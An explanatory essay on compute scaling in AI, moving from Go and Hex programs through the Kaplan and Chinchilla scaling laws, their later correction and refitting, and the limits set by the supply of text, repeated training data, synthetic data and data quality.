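Deep Blue's victory was weak evidence of what computers could do at other tasks, even at another board game. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years, or longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000.

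The best pruning methods let a program search as if each turn offered only the square root of the actual number of moves. That is about 19 at the start of a Go game, compared with 5.5 for Belle in chess, so looking eight plies ahead takes about 20,000 times as much computation in Go. Programmers also lacked a good formula for scoring the positions at the end of the search, because the number of stones on the board is a poor guide to who is winning.

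Progress came from a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006. The program plays out many games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often, so it needs no scoring formula. Programs using this method soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks that identify promising moves and evaluate positions, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

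AlphaGo also had about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, by Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate. But under the old method, that increase would have deepened the search by only about three plies.

Across 104 results for Go programs, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess. The similarity means little because they converted Go ranks and handicaps into Elo points. Computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in ratings, and a program's rating typically differed from the fitted line by about 400 points. A forecaster who knew only a program's computing power could not have predicted whether it would beat a given opponent.

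### Exchanging training for search

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learns entirely by playing against itself, so a developer can use more computation to train the network for longer as well as to search more before each move. Jones measured the effects of both in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and had saved versions play each other.

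Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play, whatever the size of the board. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results from small boards accurately predicted those from larger ones. This is strong evidence that playing strength rises regularly with compute, but the largest runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, around a six-millionth of Chinchilla's training compute.

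Jones also found that, on the 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times the compute could search about 15 times less and still play equally well. A network that searched 64 positions per move could therefore search about four. Whether the extra training reduces total compute depends on how much the network will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes 100 units of compute and all later play takes 300. Ten times the training would raise the total from 400 to 1,020. If later play took 3,000, the same change would lower the total from 3,100 to 1,200. Developers of language models face a similar choice between training and inference compute.

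Such rates may not carry over from one game to another. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. When they extended their curve to DeepMind's systems for Go and chess, those systems fell well below the predicted best performance. If the curve applies, DeepMind could have got stronger players from the same training compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. But the curve may be wrong for Go and chess, because they have different rules from Connect Four and Pentago and far more possible moves, whereas Jones could extrapolate from small boards to large ones within a single game, Hex.

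## Controlled experiments on language models: how error falls as computation grows

Jones could predict results on large Hex boards from small ones because he trained all his networks the same way. Language model developers use the same idea to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the size they want to build.

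### How a scaling experiment works

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide such an experiment into four stages. The researchers first choose a recipe, which covers the network's design, the mix of text and the training settings. Two settings that cause trouble later are the batch size, which is the number of tokens the network processes before each change to its parameters, and the learning rate, which controls how large each change is. Their best values depend on scale, so a recipe often contains a rule instead of a fixed value. For example, a rule in *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model description from the open-source project Marin, includes a factor that halves the learning rate when the number of training tokens grows tenfold.

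In the second stage, the researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that the models typically differ only in these two respects. In the third stage, the researchers measure each model's loss, usually on text kept out of the training data, and in the fourth they fit a curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a loss of 4.0 and the best one trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP has a loss of 3.6. If the loss follows a power law, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by 0.9, so the best model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP should have a loss of 3.24. Researchers can train that model to check the prediction. Real experiments use dozens or hundreds of runs because a single loss is noisy and because two points aren't enough to tell whether the curve is a power law.

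### The first laws, 2017 and 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in four fields, using about 50 years of processor time. They trained networks on small fractions of each data set, roughly doubling the fraction each time and searching for the best network at each step. In every field, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. Most of the measured exponents were much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that earlier theory had suggested.

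| Field | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Image recognition | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | about 0.13 | about 200 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Two different network designs for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also describe limits at both ends of the power law. Networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object did little better than guessing, and with enough data any network should reach an error it can't reduce.

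Kaplan and colleagues extended the method in 2020 to the Transformer, the network design behind most later language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and their data sets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data were plentiful, the loss followed

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

so doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%. The loss depended much less on the network's shape. At a fixed size, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect.

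"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.05. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. If the largest run grew fourfold every year, an increase of that size would take ten years. But an 11% cut is not trivial, since it lowers a loss of 3 to 2.67, which reduces the perplexity from 20 to about 14.

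Under this law, the loss would approach zero as computation grew. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to flatten out before reaching zero, because text is never perfectly predictable, but they saw no sign of flattening in their runs.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data. Their models ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and their training runs from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways:

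1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of computation.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes with each. A small model got many tokens and a large one few. Plotted against size, the losses formed a valley, and a parabola fitted to the valley gave the best size.
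3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because many different words can reasonably follow the same passage. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

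For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083. The same calculation shows what was wrong with Gopher, the older model with about the same compute budget.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
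| Extra loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was so large that its limited size added very little to its error, while its shortage of data added five times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's computing budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. That budget was about 190 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets, and they trained Chinchilla to test the calculation. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection of text, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher.

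This is a strong result for such a long extrapolation, though some of the difference may have other causes. Chinchilla was trained on more text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. They also trained it with a newer method of adjusting the parameters, which by itself lowers the loss. They compared only these two models at that scale and tested none at intermediate scales.

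### Why the two laws disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found roughly C^0.50. Under the first rule, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Under the second, both should grow 3.2 times. After a thousandfold increase in computation, the first rule gives a model about five times as large as the second does. Developers had mostly followed the first rule, and GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

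Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate was the cause. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, long enough for about 130 billion tokens, and had taken their results for shorter runs from partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. This makes short runs look worse than they would if the learning rate had been lowered by the time they ended.

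Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected features of the experiment one after another. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two data sets.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
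| Also count the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, but with settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their large batches. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.72.

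Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count the computation in a model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This omission hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest ones the last layer did about 90% of the computation. Their warm-up, the period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models should have finished training before it was over. Finally, their batches of about 500,000 tokens were so large that a small model trained on the best number of tokens would have updated its parameters only a few hundred times. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

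Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if the Chinchilla law were true. Kaplan and colleagues had also left the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with a million other parameters has 4.7 million in this table, while one with 1.5 billion others has only about 54 million. When they left out the table and considered only the model sizes studied in 2020, the Chinchilla law gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Kaplan and colleagues could therefore have measured 0.73 even if the correct long-run exponent was 0.50.

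Porian and colleagues give the fuller account, since they also explain the unadjusted 0.88 and trained models on about the same scale as the original study. But both papers trace the error to features of small models that fade as models grow. Nothing about the original curve would have revealed the error. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the faulty experiment, a power law accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than in the corrected one. A close fit over the measured range is therefore weak evidence that the curve will continue.

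Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, at 2023 scale, correcting this mistake by switching from the first rule to the second was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much computation.

Pearce and Song also explain why the two groups reported different exponents for the loss itself. Kaplan and colleagues had no E in their formula, so they measured how quickly the whole loss falls and got an exponent of 0.05. After subtracting E, the rest falls with an exponent of about 0.18. Ten times the computation then removes about a third of the loss that training can remove, and halving that part takes about 50 times the computation. The two exponents differ mostly because they measure different quantities, rather than because the groups disagree about how fast models improve.

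### What changed when Epoch AI refitted the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave different estimates of how many training tokens per parameter a model with Chinchilla's computing budget should have. The first two implied about 20, but the formula from the third implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

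| Constant | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α (size) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β (data) | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow margin of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the paper had used fewer than 500.

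The refitted formula supports the way Hoffmann and colleagues actually trained Chinchilla. When a computing budget is divided in the best way between model size and data, making the model 1% larger and its data 1% smaller should leave the loss unchanged. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that it should have had more data, while the refitted constants give 0.028 for both.

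The published and refitted formulas differ by only about 3% for Chinchilla itself, but the correction matters a great deal for long-range predictions. With 300 times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula (before rounding) gives a loss of 1.79. Under the refitted formula, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.82.

The new constants also remove some support for the theory that models learn separate skills in order of frequency. That theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26 when the size exponent is 0.35. The published data exponent of 0.28 was close to this prediction, but the refitted value is 0.37.

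Other work supports the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it close to the best ratio on a different collection of text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced four kinds of error into the models' parameter counts, and the main results held even when the errors were sizable. Systematic errors did the most harm, such as adding the same number to every count, which distorts the counts of small models most. Leaving out the embeddings in 2020 was much the same kind of mistake.

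Many developers nevertheless train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. If the refitted formula holds for Llama's recipe, a model with about 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would have needed four times as much computation to generate each token, so the smaller model can use less computation overall if it has many users. Someone who knew only the training compute of these two models would expect the smaller one to be much better.

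### One recipe, one body of text, one measure

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs lower the curve without changing its slope. But they compared fairly similar designs, and a larger change can alter the slope. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that Hestness and colleagues had used for text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Several later improvements to the Transformer together hardly changed its slope. All these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the gap at today's scale is an extrapolation too. Still, even a carefully measured scaling law from before the Transformer appeared in 2017 would have been a poor guide to later models.

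Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on a collection of web pages and on computer code, and the exponent for the best model size was 0.50 for the web pages and 0.53 for the code. The best way to divide computation between model size and training text therefore seems to vary little between these kinds of text. But a loss of 2.0 on one data set can't be compared with 2.0 on another, because some text is easier to predict. The formula also assumes fresh text, and repeated text reduces the loss less.

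Even with the same networks and data, the exponent depends on how error is measured, so a law fitted to loss cannot be assumed to hold for test scores. Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.31 when they counted a picture as wrong if the network's first guess was wrong, and 0.49 when they counted it as wrong only if all of the first five guesses were wrong. Halving the error takes about nine times the data by the first measure and four times by the second.

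### How far the curve can be extended

Much recent work examines the choices researchers make when they fit the curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) varied eight of them, including the formula, the learning rate and the range of model sizes. Leaving out the largest models greatly changed the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Many papers describe their choices too briefly for anyone to repeat the work.

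*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The method fits parabolas to the errors of runs with equal compute. It can give a wrong answer even with noise-free data, because a parabola is symmetrical and the true error curve is steeper on one side. On Meta's runs for Llama 3, the method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the whole formula. But this would have wasted only 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $1.4 million, because the error curve is nearly flat around its minimum.

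The computation needed to reach a given loss is much harder to predict than the loss from a given amount of computation, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. By the refitted formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice its training compute, so a small uncertainty about the loss becomes a large uncertainty about the computation.

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much extrapolations from the same training runs can differ. They took four published sets of runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, and then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold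 a year, developers would reach that loss about two to three and a half years later on the pessimistic curve. A more thorough search for the best constants narrows the range but doesn't always eliminate it. On a set of artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

All these curves share one formula, which may be wrong. At very small amounts of data it gives an infinite loss, although a model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that two statistical methods with no fixed formula had almost half the error on the Chinchilla runs, but such methods don't yield interpretable constants. *Skaling* (2026) keeps a formula but lets the effects of size and data interact. On one large set of runs, when both formulas were fitted to the full set, the new one was hardly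 better than the old one at predicting distant results (an error of 2.3 against 2.5), but when both were fitted to a limited selection, it was about six times as accurate. The usual margins of error assume that the formula is right, so they don't include the error from using a wrong one. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, found that standard margins were too narrow beyond the measured range.

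The best check on a loss forecast is to publish it before the run begins. Marin did this in 2026 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active, and a budget of 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model's loss was lower than the predicted 2.252. An unexpectedly low loss is still a forecast error, and at this scale an error of even 1% can be as large as the improvement from doubling the computation.

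## How the supply and quality of data limit what computation can buy

The Chinchilla formula assumes fresh text, so using it to predict the result of a larger run also assumes a larger supply of such text. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers divide it evenly between model size and data, the amount of text they need doubles every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of text on the web at about 3% a year.

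The formula also shows how much a shortage of data adds to a model's loss. Its data term, B/D^β, depends only on the number of tokens, so a larger model does not reduce it. By the refitted formula, with unrounded exponents, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.0815 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.0752. The table shows how the sum of these two terms, which is all the loss that training can remove, changes as computation grows.

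| Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens | Model and data grow together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.075 | 0 |

If the data stays fixed, the first tenfold increase in computation achieves nearly as much as it would if the data grew too, but the gap then widens quickly. A thousandfold increase with fixed data achieves about as much as a 36-fold increase with growing data. Even an infinitely large model trained on the fixed data would achieve no more than a 62-fold increase with growing data.

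### Using the same text again

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text more than once. Until 2023 most large language models made a single pass through their data, and some researchers advised against a second. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) tested repetition with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion.

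They then replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and their experiments put it at about 15. For a trillion different tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
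|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| 100 | 100 trillion | 16.0 trillion |

Training for four passes over the same text is almost as good as training on four times as much fresh text. Increasing the passes from 40 to 100 takes two and a half times the computation for a gain of 7%, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 trillion fresh tokens.

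Even this is optimistic about heavy repetition, because under the formula an extra pass can never do harm. In practice, a network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. This happened to some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including ones trained for 44 passes. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's team left most such runs out when fitting the formula. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts suffer from repetition sooner than ordinary networks. The rule of four passes may therefore be too generous for many of the leading open models, which are now mixtures of experts.

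Repetition also makes small trial runs less reliable, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). In an invented example, a developer has 10 billion tokens of excellent mathematical text and wants it to make up a tenth of the training data. A trial run on 10 billion tokens would use a tenth of the collection once, while a full run on 10 trillion tokens would go through the whole collection 100 times. Both runs use the same mix of data, but the trial contains no repetition, so its loss is a poor guide to the full run.

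### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that language models would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because they assumed that about half of good training text had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than such collections, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that text could be reused. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028 in a revision with the same title.

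The new estimate starts from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, each with about 7,000 bytes of text, at about 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, it puts the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this text without much loss of quality, and that training on it several times would multiply its value by up to five. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

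Training data sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that models would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. Their median estimate was 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, assuming about 20 tokens per parameter. If developers trained smaller models on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3, the stock would run out sooner, in 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter and as early as 2025 with a hundred times as many.

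Published figures since then suggest slower growth. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, used 15.5 trillion tokens, hardly more than Llama 3's 15 trillion in 2024. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, used more than 32 trillion, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year from Llama 3. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have given 86 trillion. At 1.5-fold a year, data sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2032. If growth returned to 2.4-fold, they would reach that size in late 2028.

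Projecting from computation gives a similar date. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 500 times the upper end of the range for most of the 2026 Claude models, and at fourfold annual growth, runs would reach that size in about four and a half years. The median of 2028 therefore looks somewhat early, and no published figures support the 2025 scenario. But the leading American developers do not publish their token counts, and they may have used far more text than DeepSeek.

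Progress would continue for a time after developers ran out of new training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that enlarging models while keeping the training data fixed at 300 trillion tokens could improve them as much as about a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute, before the gains levelled off.

### Ample computation and fixed data

That calculation assumes today's training methods, which researchers designed for scarce computation and plentiful text. Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do in the opposite case. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but used as much computation as was useful.

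With the usual training method, extra computation soon made models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text less well than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes through the data for each. Much stronger weight decay fixed this by continually pulling the parameters towards zero, which makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards a limit of 3.43.

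Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of all these methods, even with unlimited computation. They also trained one small model to imitate eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit, so the method need not require more computation per answer.

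A fivefold gain is large, but it makes up for less than two years of growth in data at 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3 was also trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the experiments used. Kim and colleagues' curves predict that the gain will persist with more text, but that is a very long extrapolation.

Developers with spare computation can also filter their data less. They discard most of the web before training, and a popular filter, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 2% of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five filters with no filter at all, starting from the same 670 million tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. These larger models even improved when the researchers added web pages with their words shuffled, perhaps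 because a page that mentions both "France" and "Paris" is informative in any order.

If this holds at full scale, the usable stock is several times larger than Villalobos and colleagues assumed, because they excluded at least 60% of web text as low quality. But using the extra text takes a lot of compute. Mohri and colleagues predict that a collection of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times the upper end of the range for most Claude models of 2026. With less compute, moderate filtering is probably better. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that training once on unfiltered text beat many passes through strictly filtered text, but that a moderate filter with some repetition was likely to beat both.

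### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. Critics worry about "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models lose more of the variety of human writing with each generation. To guard against this, developers commonly have the model rewrite human documents, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and mix the results with ordinary text.

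Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models to compare mixtures of web text and synthetic text. When a third of the text was rewritten and the rest came from the web, models with large data budgets reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks that a model had composed from keywords was clearly worse. The rewritten text showed no sign of causing model collapse, but the textbooks produced the pattern that theorists had predicted for it. The study covered only one generation of models, so it is weak evidence about what would happen after many.

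Kang and colleagues did not count the computation that went into writing the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, did, using the formula

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × Nᵣ × R × D

The first term is the usual computation for training. In the second, Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and R is the share of training text that it rewrites. The 4 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter per token to read the original and 2 to write the new version. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained and rewrites a third of the text, it adds 22% to the computation.

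They found that rewriting still helped, and helped more at larger scales. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They predicted the larger run's loss to within 1.1%, using runs with at most a thirty-third of its compute. The finished model was slightly worse than its rewriter on average, but it beat the rewriter on 10 of 16 collections of text with about a tenth of the training compute.

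A second experiment, by Roberts and colleagues, is more relevant to a shortage of text. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite those tokens, and then trained a new model of the same size on the originals and rewrites together. The rewriter had learned almost nothing from other sources, apart from 1,000 sample documents rewritten by a stronger model. When a model was trained on the original text alone, its loss began to rise after about three passes. Training on the mixture did better than the best run on the original text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Rewriting can therefore get more out of a fixed body of text than repetition does, at least at this small scale.

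Researchers disagree about whether larger models benefit more from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less of it, while *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found larger gains for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues compared synthetic text with fresh web pages, of which they had plenty, whereas the other experiment had only 200 million tokens of real text, so the alternative to synthetic text was repeating them.

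Rewriting text cannot add facts that neither the source nor the rewriter contains. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company PleIAs expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this text came within 5 percentage points of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on multiple-choice tests, despite training on a small fraction as many tokens. But it did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. Synthetic text has eased the shortage more than the 2024 forecast could have allowed for, but nobody has published a test of it at close to 300 trillion tokens.

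### Better data compared with better models

Developers have gathered better data as well as more of it, and in September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that measures how much the better data helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers searched a far larger part of the web and trained a program to pick out the most useful pages.

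They then trained models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best way to divide the computation between model size and data. They compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on different kinds of text are not comparable. They measured the gain from a new recipe or collection as how many times more computation the old one would need to reach the same score.

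At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and the better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Because these gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and on that basis data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

Patel and Han also concluded that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent. Adding a fixed bonus for each recipe and each collection accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. But if the efficiency gains were fully independent, changing both should have given a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. They measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. Either the improvements overlap, or the same rise in score corresponds to less computation at some levels than at others. The ratio of data to model gains is therefore less certain than it appears from the two separate figures.

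The choice of test matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a collection from 2020 that includes patents, computer code and scientific papers, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this material helped little with English multiple-choice questions, and a programming test might have reversed the order.

They give several reasons for doubting that the result holds for large models:

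- Much of the research on models aimed to make large runs possible at all, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to have these problems, so the experiment gives such work almost no credit.
- Some improvements to models help more at larger scale or with longer passages of text. Others make answers cheaper, which training compute does not capture.
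- Small models have little room, so it matters a great deal what they learn. Large models have room to spare and may gain more from a bigger, less selective collection, as Mohri and colleagues found.
- Strict selection leaves less text. A frontier model trained on up to a hundred times the usual number of tokens per parameter would have to repeat a small collection dozens of times.

These reasons are strong because the largest runs in the experiment used a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at the top of the range for most recent Claude models. The experiment is good evidence that data work can matter more than model design in small pretraining runs, but it does not establish this for frontier models. It also does not cover synthetic text or reinforcement learning.

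### What a trend in computation leaves out

The historical relation between computation and ability comes from years when developers were also collecting more text and selecting it better. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better data makes each operation 1.5 times as effective, close to the 1.51 that Patel and Han measured. Effective compute then grows sixfold. If a study counts only operations, the results of a sixfold increase will appear to come from a fourfold one, and the study will overstate the benefit of each further tenfold increase in computation by about 29%. If the data then stopped improving, a forecast based on that study would be too high even if its prediction of computing power were exactly right.

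Other studies allow for improvement over time and call whatever computation cannot explain "algorithmic progress". Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this remainder is better data, though he grants that new designs and training methods had recently begun to contribute more. The distinction matters for forecasting because algorithms and data have different limits. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms indefinitely, but most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a selection only so far.

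Synthetic text adds an error because the usual formula for training compute leaves out the computation used to generate it. PleIAs used a 12-billion-parameter model to write its questions, and generating each token took nearly seven times as much computation as training the 600-million-parameter model on it once.

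## Whether lower prediction error tells us what a model can do

Patel and Han judged their models by benchmark scores instead of loss, and most people care about loss only as a guide to ability. A scaling law predicts only the loss. Predicting what a future model will be able to do requires a second step, from loss to ability, and the evidence for that step is much weaker.

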